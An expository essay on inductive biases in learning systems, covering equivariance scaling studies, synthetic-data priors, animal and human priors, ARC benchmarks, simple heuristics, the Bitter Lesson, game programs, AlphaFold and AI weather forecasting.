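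Convolution did not turn out to be a handicap on large datasets either. Many comparisons had set new transformers against old ResNets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that an updated convolutional network did at least as well as similarly sized Swin transformers after training on a large collection of images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a much larger collection, of about 4 billion images. Their best network scored 90.4%, while three leading transformers had scored between 90.2% and 90.45% with similar or greater amounts of computation. Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from other teams' papers, so the training methods differed, but the results make a large disadvantage for convolution unlikely.

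Building in convolution therefore let the learner manage with fewer images, but it made little difference when images were plentiful. It remains useful because many designers still have few images. *X-Distill* (2026) gives medical diagnosis and factory quality control as examples of fields where convolutional networks are still popular for this reason.

### Two ways to supply a symmetry

Photographs only roughly satisfy the assumptions behind convolution. For example, a patch of blue is more likely to be sky near the top of a picture than near the bottom. By contrast, rotational symmetry is exact for a molecule in empty space. Rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms by the same amount. Experiments on such problems can measure how much it helps to build in an assumption that is certainly true.

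A function *f* is equivariant under rotation if *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*) for every input *x* and every rotation *g*. Newton's second law is an example, because rotating all the forces on an object rotates its acceleration in the same way. Ordinary neural networks generally lack this property. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, show why with a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The operation leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, so if it were equivariant, it would also leave the arrow unchanged after a 180-degree rotation to (−1, −1). Instead, it returns (0, 0).

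A designer can avoid the problem by giving the network only distances and angles, which don't change under rotation, but then the parts of the network can't pass information about directions to each other. Other networks keep arrows and more complicated geometric objects internally, but allow only operations whose output rotates with their input. For example, a layer may multiply an entire arrow by a number that doesn't depend on the molecule's orientation, but may not change the arrow's coordinates separately. A designer can also turn each molecule into a standard pose, apply an ordinary network, and turn the answer back. This can make predictions jump when a shape is nearly symmetrical. If a small dent is all that determines the pose of an otherwise perfect sphere, moving the dent can turn the whole pose.

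*Data augmentation* changes the training data rather than the network. The designer trains the network on randomly rotated copies of the examples, with the answers rotated to match, until it learns to treat all orientations alike. This works with any network, but the resulting symmetry is only approximate and may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

### Two studies of rotational symmetry at scale

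*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on simulated collisions of three to ten rigid objects. Given the objects at two moments, the networks had to predict their positions at a third. One network was an ordinary transformer, and the other was a similar transformer with equivariance under rotation, reflection and shifts in position. Both treated the objects as rigid and ignored the order in which their surface pieces were listed, so even the ordinary network had some of the physics built in.

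In the experiments on data, both networks had the same computing budget, and the number of distinct examples varied by a factor of 100,000. Without data augmentation, the equivariant network did better throughout, and its lead grew as examples became scarcer. Data augmentation, which teaches the ordinary network the symmetry instead of building it in, closed this gap on this problem when that network went through the same examples thousands of times.

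The experiments on computing power gave a different result. Here the networks had practically unlimited data and saw each example only once, so augmentation made no difference. Brehmer and colleagues varied the budget *C* from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and fitted a curve to the lowest error each network could reach:

- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / *C*^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / *C*^0.236

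Over the tested range, the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's. According to the first curve, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so these results don't show whether the advantage would grow or shrink with more computation.

The advantage may also be much smaller in practice, because *C* is a theoretical count of operations. Networks with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant network used the processors less efficiently. A designer who pays for computing by the hour might therefore get little of the thirteenfold saving until engineers improve the software.

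Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage does grow. They trained networks on 34 million molecular samples to predict energies and the forces on atoms. All the networks pass messages between nearby atoms. Three have rotational symmetry built in, and one does not. The table shows the fitted exponents. A larger exponent means the error falls faster as the designer adds computation, data or parameters.

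| Network | Computation | Data | Parameters | Error falls by, with 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 2.7 times |
| EGNN (uses arrows) | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 3.3 times |
| GemNet-OC (uses distances and angles) | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 5.8 times |
| eSEN (uses more complex geometric objects) | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 16 times |

The last column follows from the exponents for computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical processors, and the more structured networks still improved faster, which removes the main practical reservation about the collision study. They conclude that designers should not rely on a network to learn such a symmetry, especially at large scale.

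However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have it built in, yet their exponents for computation range from 0.173 to 0.403. That difference must come from something else, such as how much detail each network captures about the arrangement of the atoms. GemNet-OC's messages, for example, depend on four atoms at once, and allowing more complex geometric objects within eSEN also raised its exponent. The change from the unconstrained network to EGNN comes closest to adding only the symmetry, and it raised the exponent by just 0.031. So the experiment is strong evidence that a well-chosen geometric design helps, but weaker evidence that equivariance alone does.

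Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried supplying the symmetry as a soft bias. They gave the unconstrained network five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and added its errors on them, as a penalty, to the quantity it was trained to minimise. This slightly improved the exponent for data and worsened the one for parameters, while the exponent for computation stayed at about 0.14. Processing six molecules instead of one took six times the computation, which on the fitted curve makes the error nearly 30% higher for a given computing budget. They tested only one simple form of penalty, so other soft biases might do better, including the penalties on individual connections that Wilson recommends.

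A further test used only 1% of the molecules and 100 training passes. Augmentation prevented the unconstrained network from overfitting and restored its exponent to 0.14, the same as with new data. Augmentation made up for the missing data, as it had in the collision study, but the lead of the structured network, eSEN, still grew with more computation.

The two studies got different results on whether the advantage grows and on how network size affects error. In the collision study, extra parameters reduced the ordinary network's error faster than the equivariant network's, with exponents of 0.909 and 0.348. In the molecular study, the equivariant networks had the larger exponents. The studies used different tasks and networks. For the collision study, Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers that they made as similar as they could. For the molecular study, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left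 out ordinary transformers because training became unstable at larger sizes, so their unconstrained network may be a weak baseline, like the old ResNets in the image comparisons. Both studies used far less compute than the largest language models, which by 2024 had reached about 10²⁵ operations.

Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the evidence as conflicting and reject any general rule for or against equivariance. They cite experiments with the standard-pose method in which networks with the built-in symmetry improved faster as data increased, but augmentation sometimes gave better accuracy on small datasets. Researchers usually expect the opposite, that a correct assumption helps most when data are scarce. Lippmann and Hamprecht also point out that specialised networks take longer to run and are harder to train. None of the fitted curves include the time people spend building and debugging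 the network, which is the scarcest resource for many teams.

### Priors taught through synthetic data

A designer can use augmentation to teach a network one assumption through examples, and can teach it an entire prior in a similar way. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts one column of a table from the others, such as whether each patient has a disease. Its designers wrote a program that invents tables. For each table, the program draws a random system of causes and effects, favouring simple ones, and uses it to generate the rows. The designers then trained a transformer on millions of these tables to predict the labels of some rows from labelled rows in the same table.

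The network takes the labelled rows of a real table as input and predicts the labels of the rest without further training. If the original training went well, its predictions approximate those of Bayes' rule, with the table-inventing program as the prior. The first version was meant for tables with up to 1,000 labelled rows. The second, published in January 2025, was meant for up to 10,000, and TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, for up to 50,000. In tests, the second version did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours.

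This method lets a designer state assumptions that would be hard to express in a network's architecture. The assumptions are also easier to inspect than those of most neural networks, because anyone can run the program and look at the tables it generates. But the designers still chose which processes the program uses to generate them. If a real table comes from a process unlike any of those, there is no more reason to expect good predictions from the network than from any other learner with a misspecified prior.

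### A reward for good reasoning

Many built-in assumptions are only a designer's guess about what will help, whereas the symmetry of a molecule is a fact of physics. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report on the guess that a language model will solve mathematical problems better if it structures its work clearly and checks its answers. They trained two models by reinforcement learning, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion. The models tried each problem 16 times, and training made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The models saw no solutions written by people during this training.

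Tang and colleagues needed a hand-designed reward to get structured solutions and self-checking from the smaller model. The trillion-parameter model learned to do both without it, and the researchers call such rewards "completely redundant" at that size. The larger model also learned faster. It solved 89.1% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller model solved 71.7% after 5,200.

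This observation is not a controlled test of the reward, because they ran all their ablations (experiments that change or remove one component at a time) on the smaller model. They did not measure whether the extra reward would have helped the larger model learn faster or reason better.

Increasing the model's size removed the need for one piece of advice about how to reason, but the designers kept other hand-designed parts of the training at both sizes. Each attempt earned one point for a correct answer and another for marking off the reasoning and the answer in a required format. The smaller model added endless garbled text after its answers when the designers tried a looser format. They also decided when to favour long answers, when to shorten them and how difficult the problems should be.

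The larger model may also have learned the habits from people. Its solutions contain remarks such as "brain fart" and "nailed it", which Tang and colleagues trace to internet discussions in the text it first trained on. That text presumably also contains many solutions with numbered steps. Training on human text also produced most of the preference for simple sequences in the GPT-2 experiment by Goldblum and colleagues.

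Another result suggests why the smaller model needed help. It scored 86.2% on the 2024 competition when trained on solutions written by a more expert model, compared with 71.2% when it learned by trial and error. It was therefore large enough to reason much better than it had learned to by trial and error. The hand-designed reward probably helped by directing its search towards kinds of solution it would rarely have tried.

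### When the test data differ from the training data

Most of these experiments test a network on data from the same source as its training data, which can make a useful assumption look like a mistake. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a network that learns to draw samples from probability distributions. One version has scale equivariance built in, so that if the distribution is stretched, the samples stretch to match. This version did somewhat worse than the version without it on the family of distributions used in training, but better on modified families. According to the paper, this is probably because the version without it had learned the typical scale of the original family, which helped on that family and hurt on the others.

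Symmetries that a network learns from data may also hold less well on new data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) introduces a way to measure an image network's equivariance, or how closely it respects a symmetry. The network's size, amount of training data and training method could each affect equivariance more than whether it was convolutional. But every type of network was less equivariant on test images and unfamiliar kinds of image than on its training images. Networks designed to be equivariant also broke the symmetry to some extent, mainly because they represent images on a grid too coarse to record fine detail accurately.

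Less built-in structure doesn't always make a network more fragile. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs that show everyday objects from odd angles and in unusual places. The largest Vision Transformer, which has less built-in structure than a ResNet, had the correct label among its top five predictions for 82.1% of these photographs, compared with 80.0% for the large ResNet. However, the transformer had been trained on 300 million images, and its top prediction was still right for only 61.7% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 88.55% of the more ordinary ones in ImageNet.

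The experiments on symmetry also do not account for the risk that the assumption is false, because the researchers chose problems where it holds. An assumption can be right for one task and wrong for another, even with the same photographs. Kolesnikov and colleagues usually showed their networks mirror images of the training photographs, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when mirrored. They left these out when the task was to say which way an object was facing, because mirroring would have made the label wrong.

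The collision problem is symmetrical only because Brehmer and colleagues gave the networks the direction of gravity as part of the input and rotated it along with the scene. If a designer forgot to include it, an exactly equivariant network shown a motionless ball in mid-air could never predict that the ball would fall, however many falling balls it had trained on, because nothing in its input would distinguish down from any other direction. An ordinary network could learn to predict the fall from the examples if down was always the same direction in its coordinates.

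## Experiments on what people and animals bring to a task

Researchers can choose which assumptions to build into each network they compare, but they can't simply remove an assumption from a person or a fly. Instead, they can breed flies for many generations under conditions that favour one assumption over another, or alter a task so that the assumptions people usually rely on no longer help.

### When selection favours learning

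Biologists often explain learning as an adaptation to change, because an inborn response suits only the conditions in which it evolved. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens argued that "change" covers both how stable the best action is from one generation to the next and, separately, how reliably an animal's own experience indicates the best action.

Suppose flies can lay their eggs in medium A or medium B, and A is the better one in 90% of generations. A fly with an inborn preference for A chooses correctly 90% of the time. If early experience indicates the better medium 80% of the time, a fly that relies on it does worse, so selection favours the inborn preference. If A is better in only 60% of generations, the fly that learns does better. Learning is the better strategy when experience identifies the best action more often than a fixed preference would. Change between generations favours learning,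 but change within a lifetime works against it, because what a fly learned when young may be false by the time it lays its eggs.

A fly that combined both sources by Bayes' rule would gain nothing here from a single experience. The inborn odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A, and an experience that is right 80% of the time shifts them by a factor of only 4, so the fly should still choose A. Two independent experiences pointing to B would shift the odds by a factor of 16 and reverse the choice. The benefit of learning therefore depends on the combined reliability of everything the animal can find out before it has to act.

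Dunlap and Stephens tested the model on fruit flies over 30 generations. They varied how often the better egg-laying medium changed between generations and how reliably early experience of quinine, a bitter chemical, indicated which medium was better. They bred each generation from eggs laid in the better medium. Learning improved in the lines where experience was reliable and the better medium was unpredictable. Where the better medium stayed the same and experience was unreliable, selection worked against learning and favoured a fixed preference.

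In a later experiment, which lasted 40 generations, they paired quinine with colours and with odours. In some lines only the odour was a reliable warning, and in others only the colour was. Each line became quicker to learn from the warning that had been reliable for its ancestors and slower to learn from the other. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know before they have much experience, cites this to support the idea that a species' past shapes what it learns easily.

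Evolution can therefore produce soft biases, which set how much evidence an animal needs to learn each kind of association, as well as fixed responses and open-minded learning. The review gives other examples. Rats readily associate a taste with later sickness, and a light or sound with an electric shock, but they learn the opposite pairings less easily. Some foraging birds prefer to move on from a place where they have just found food, presumably because they have emptied it. These biases save time in the wild, but a rat would learn slowly in a laboratory where flashing lights caused nausea.

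### A video game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such assumptions. They built several versions of a game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They didn't tell the players any of this. A different group of 120 people played each version, and all versions had the same layout and shortest solution.

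| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects looked like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
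| Objects were plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues were missing | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. The last version in the table was so tedious that many players gave up, even though Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. An average over the people who finished probably understates how hard that version was.

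Players used the objects' appearance to decide what to aim for. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Misleading appearances slowed players more than uninformative ones. When spikes and enemies looked like ice cream and coins, and ladders looked like fire, players took 1.8 minutes longer than with plain blocks, which is as long as the whole original game took.

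Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as "distinct objects are worth exploring" and "things that look alike behave alike", matter more than specific ones, such as "ladders are for climbing". Their times only partly support this, because the versions that removed a general assumption had already removed a specific one. Turning the objects into plain blocks multiplied the original time by 2.4, and then adding decoys multiplied it by a further 1.8, from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. Disguising the empty space multiplied the original time by 2.6, and then making every platform look different multiplied it by a further 1.6. By this measure, the specific assumptions mattered more. In added minutes, the decoys had a slightly larger effect than the plain blocks, and the other two changes had equal effects. A cleaner test is difficult to design, because hiding which things are objects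 also makes them unrecognisable.

They also point out that infants acquire the general assumptions first. Babies have some notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't quickly recognise particular objects or distinguish a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months or later. This is suggestive, but with only four assumptions to rank, there is a one in six chance that the two earliest would also be the two most important by coincidence.

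To compare people with a machine, Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game, because the best learning programs of the time could not finish the main one. People completed the small game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. When unfamiliar textures replaced the recognisable pictures, another group needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning program that sought out situations it could not predict needed about 4 million actions for either version. Even with the unfamiliar textures, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the program, so recognising the pictures accounts for only a small part of the human advantage. The rest could come from assumptions that remained useful, such as that things fall and that games have goals, or from a better way of learning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

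The program also played versions of the small game that imitated the main experiment. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised empty space had no significant effect on it, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has the assumption of visual similarity built in. The comparison makes it less likely that people slowed down merely because the altered screens were more complicated, but doesn't rule it out. A cluttered screen might hamper human eyes more than a network, and the program's averages cover only the runs in which it succeeded.

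In a final game, people's assumptions made them do worse than chance. The screen showed a robot and a princess, and more rewards were hidden in what looked like empty space. Thirty players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### The ARC tests

Dubey's players knew far more at the start than the program did. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to avoid such a mismatch, and listed the knowledge that a solver may need:

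- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other by contact.
- Some things act in pursuit of goals.
- One can count, compare and sort small numbers of things.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected, or inside one another.

The list comes from psychologists' work on the "core knowledge" of infants. It leaves out language and everything that depends on a particular culture.

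Each ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) notes that a puzzle typically gives only two to six example pairs, and that the rule changes from one puzzle to the next.

Ordinary people don't solve all of these puzzles. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* mentions a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on a public set. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while AI reasoning systems scored in single digits. The human panel averaged 60%, according to eWeek. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and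 95.8% on the second.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games instead of puzzles. As in Dubey's experiment, players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the system's, squared, up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%, so a system can complete levels and still score near zero. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

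Six months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the median player among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. For the human figures, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. (Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.)

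These results came from a set-up that let the model keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% instead of 99.9%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% when it kept its reasoning and 70.3% in the standard set-up. Faisal also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%. A fourth version of the test, planned for early 2027, will require solvers to invent new ideas.

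The program that Dubey and colleagues tested took 4 million actions to finish a simple game, whereas the 2026 models learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. The models still rely on assumptions, which they got from training on an enormous amount of human text. The ARC score doesn't count that training, only the actions taken during the game. The games are designed not to require specialised knowledge, but the test can't stop players from bringing it. The scores are therefore good evidence that a system can get useful assumptions from training instead of from evolution, but they are not evidence that it could learn this fast without such assumptions.

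Assumptions from training can also mislead. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models repeatedly mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Frogger. The people who went straight to the princess had made the same kind of mistake. GPT-5.5, for example, played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout and wasted its actions testing rules that did not apply.

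Designers who build in assumptions by hand have had more limited success. Cognizant built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into a model with only 75 million parameters, then trained it only on ARC data, in about four hours on one processor. The model solved about 76% of a public set of the original puzzles, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

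Assumptions about one game carry over even less well. The Decoder describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written supporting software, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same kind of help.

### Simple rules on small samples

People often have to judge from a handful of cases. Psychologists long thought that the simple rules people use for this save effort but reduce accuracy. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a rule that ignores information can be more accurate than a method that uses all of it.

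Their argument rests on the *bias–variance decomposition*. Imagine that a method makes the same prediction many times, each time after learning from a different random sample. Its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance measures how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. Then

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. ("Bias" here means a consistent error. An inductive bias produces this kind of error only to the extent that it is false.)

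For example, suppose a café sells an average of 12 cakes a day, and daily sales have a variance of 36. A new owner wants to estimate the average. One option is to assume that it is 10, whatever the records show. That estimate has a bias of −2 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 4. Another option is to average the sales from *n* days, which gives no bias and a variance of 36/*n*. A third is to compromise between the two. The table gives the expected squared error of each, with the compromise that works best for each amount of data. (Predicting a single day's sales would add 36 to every entry.)

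| Days of records | Always assume 10 | Use the records | Best compromise | Weight of the records in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4/5 |

With three days of records, the owner does better by ignoring them and relying on an assumption known to be false, but with 36 days, the owner does better without the assumption.

*Take-the-best* is the rule that Gigerenzer and Brighton discuss most. It is a way to judge which of two things ranks higher on some scale, such as which of two cities has more people. The user first ranks the cues by how often each one gives the right answer when it distinguishes between the two options. The user then goes down the list to the first cue that distinguishes them, follows it, and ignores the rest. If neither city is a capital and only one has a top football team, the user picks that city, even if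 the other has a university and a larger airport. A related rule, *tallying*, counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all equal weight.

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of multiple regression, take-the-best and tallying across 20 data sets from fields such as economics, biology and psychology. On the cases used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time, take-the-best 75% and tallying 73%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, tallying 69% and regression 68%. Take-the-best consulted an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7. In the problem of comparing German cities, take-the-best also predicted better than standard decision-tree and nearest-neighbour programs when the training samples were small.

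Regression estimates a separate weight for every cue while allowing for correlations between cues, so its weights vary a lot from one small sample to the next. Take-the-best estimates only the order and direction of the cues. Its three-point lead over regression is modest, though, and may not last with more data. As in the café example, more data reduce the variance of regression but don't remove the bias of a rule whose assumption is false.

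Take-the-best, which decides by the first cue that distinguishes the options, always agrees with a weighted sum if each cue's weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones, as with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If three cues matter equally, the rule goes wrong whenever the first favors one option and the other two favor the other. Tallying, which counts every cue equally, suits cues of equal weight but fails when the weights fall steeply. Both rules use little of the data because they assume a lot about the weights.

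In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that Bayesian inference becomes take-the-best or tallying as certain priors grow infinitely strong. Ordinary regression is at the other end of the same scale, where the prior has no influence. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a practical way to move between the two ends. The method fits the simple rule to the data, then runs a regression with a penalty for departing from the weights that the rule implies. A very large penalty reproduces the simple rule, and a penalty of zero gives ordinary regression.

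In Parpart and colleagues' comparisons, priors of intermediate strength did better than either extreme, like the compromises in the café example. They conclude that discarding information is never optimal if computation is unlimited. On this account, the simple rules beat regression because they make stronger assumptions, and a softer version of the same assumptions would do even better. The rules' success on small samples is therefore evidence against assuming less when data are scarce.

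The simple rules can still be useful despite the reply. Its conclusion ignores the effort of computing, which people can't ignore, and somebody still has to choose the strength of the prior. In the café example, the best weights depend on how far the assumed 10 is from the truth, which the owner doesn't know. With three days of records, the best compromise has an error of 3. An owner who gave the records and the assumption equal weight would have an error of 4, the same as one who ignored the records.

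## The record of systems in practical use

Laboratory comparisons hold conditions fixed, usually for a few weeks or months. A system in practical use may last for years, during which computing gets cheaper, data accumulate and the world changes. The best-known account of how well built-in knowledge works over such long periods is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

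### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. In Sutton's account, this always helps in the short term, but in the long run progress stalls, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses more computing power for search and learning.

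Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. Sutton accepts that a designer could combine knowledge with computation, but argues that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and that human knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation less useful.

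Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that, in his words, "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

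That "only" covers a lot. Convolution is itself an assumption that people built in, as Brooks objects in *A Better Lesson*, a reply from the same month. The chess example is also mixed. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, but it judged them using thousands of hand-designed features. The history therefore supports building in less, which is weaker than Sutton's advice to leave out even simple notions of space, objects and symmetry. (In the controlled tests of equivariance, a correct symmetry still helped at the largest budgets tried.)

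### Board games

Google DeepMind's game programs are the clearest case in Sutton's favour, because the designers took out human knowledge in stages.

| Program | What the designers removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Starting point | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-designed features | Beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | The symmetry of the Go board | Won 61% of its games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and beat leading chess and shogi programs |
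| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when planning ahead | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, equal at chess and shogi, and also learned Atari video games |

AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. Its inputs included features such as whether a player could capture a stone in a "ladder", a forced chase across the board. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with only the rules and the positions of the stones. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

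A Go position has eight equivalent rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero could turn every position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry, and AlphaZero did not use it in any of its three games (chess, shogi and Go), so it had to generate more games for training. MuZero learned a model of how a game would continue. It still trained on games played by the real rules, and it was given the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions its model predicted.

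Removing knowledge did not weaken these programs, but it meant that training them took much more computation. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its practice games. David Wu's KataGo, from 2019, also learned only from self-play, but Wu put some knowledge of Go back. He gave the network features such as ladders as input and trained it to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. In 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero's method that had needed thousands of processors for two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo used 50 times less computation.

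Most of that saving came from general improvements rather than knowledge of Go. Wu removed the main improvements one at a time to estimate how much each had sped up learning. The two that were specific to Go contributed factors of 1.65 and 1.55, or about 2.6 together, while four general ones contributed about 3.6 together. The knowledge of Go still reduced the computation needed by about 60%, which matters to anyone with a smaller budget than DeepMind's.

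Strength in ordinary games was also a poor guide to coverage. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Newly trained opponents also beat a version that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Convolution had been a plausible cause of the weakness because it processes small neighbourhoods and might lose track of a large ring. Self-play had exposed programs of both architectures to few such positions.

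### Protein structure

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a 2020 competition to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, succeeded with much built-in structure. It took in the sequences of related proteins, because two positions that tend to mutate together are probably in contact. It passed information around triangles of amino acids, because the distances between three points constrain one another. It treated each amino acid as a rigid piece, had rotational symmetry built in, and was penalized for chemically impossible shapes. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

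AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped several of these assumptions. It starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them into position step by step, without rigid pieces, built-in rotational symmetry or penalties for impossible shapes. It learned about rotation through data augmentation. It still uses the triangles and the related sequences, but it processes the sequences less.

The change widened the system's coverage. AlphaFold 3 can place the atoms of proteins, DNA, RNA and drugs in one structure, whereas rigid pieces designed for amino acids cannot describe a drug molecule. The looser design also allowed new kinds of error. In a test on proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness, meaning that part of a molecule was the mirror image of the real one. It also sometimes predicted a definite shape for stretches of protein that have none.

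Newer systems have both added and removed assumptions. Boltz, an open system modelled on AlphaFold 3, restored some physics as a soft bias, using an energy term to steer the program away from collisions and wrong handedness as it places the atoms. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) removed the triangle operations and the related sequences as input, and used an almost ordinary transformer. It reached about 95% of AlphaFold 2's performance on most measures. However, most of the roughly nine million structures it learned from were predictions by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2, so it could have learned the effects of their assumptions from its training data.

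### Weather on ordinary and record-breaking days

Weather forecasting is a test of whether an assumption will fail just when people most need the system. Physics-based models use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will move. Learned models predict this from decades of past weather, which works only if new weather is similar enough to the weather they learned from. That assumption could easily fail in a record-breaking heatwave.

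*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025; journal version *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026) compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES outperformed the learned models on record-breaking extremes. The study counted a heat record whenever a place was hotter than it had been in that calendar month in any year from 1979 to 2017.

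Over the whole of 2020, the learned models usually had smaller errors than HRES. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records, and the further the temperature passed the old record, the more they underestimated it. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an implicit ceiling at past extremes, a limit that the laws of physics do not impose.

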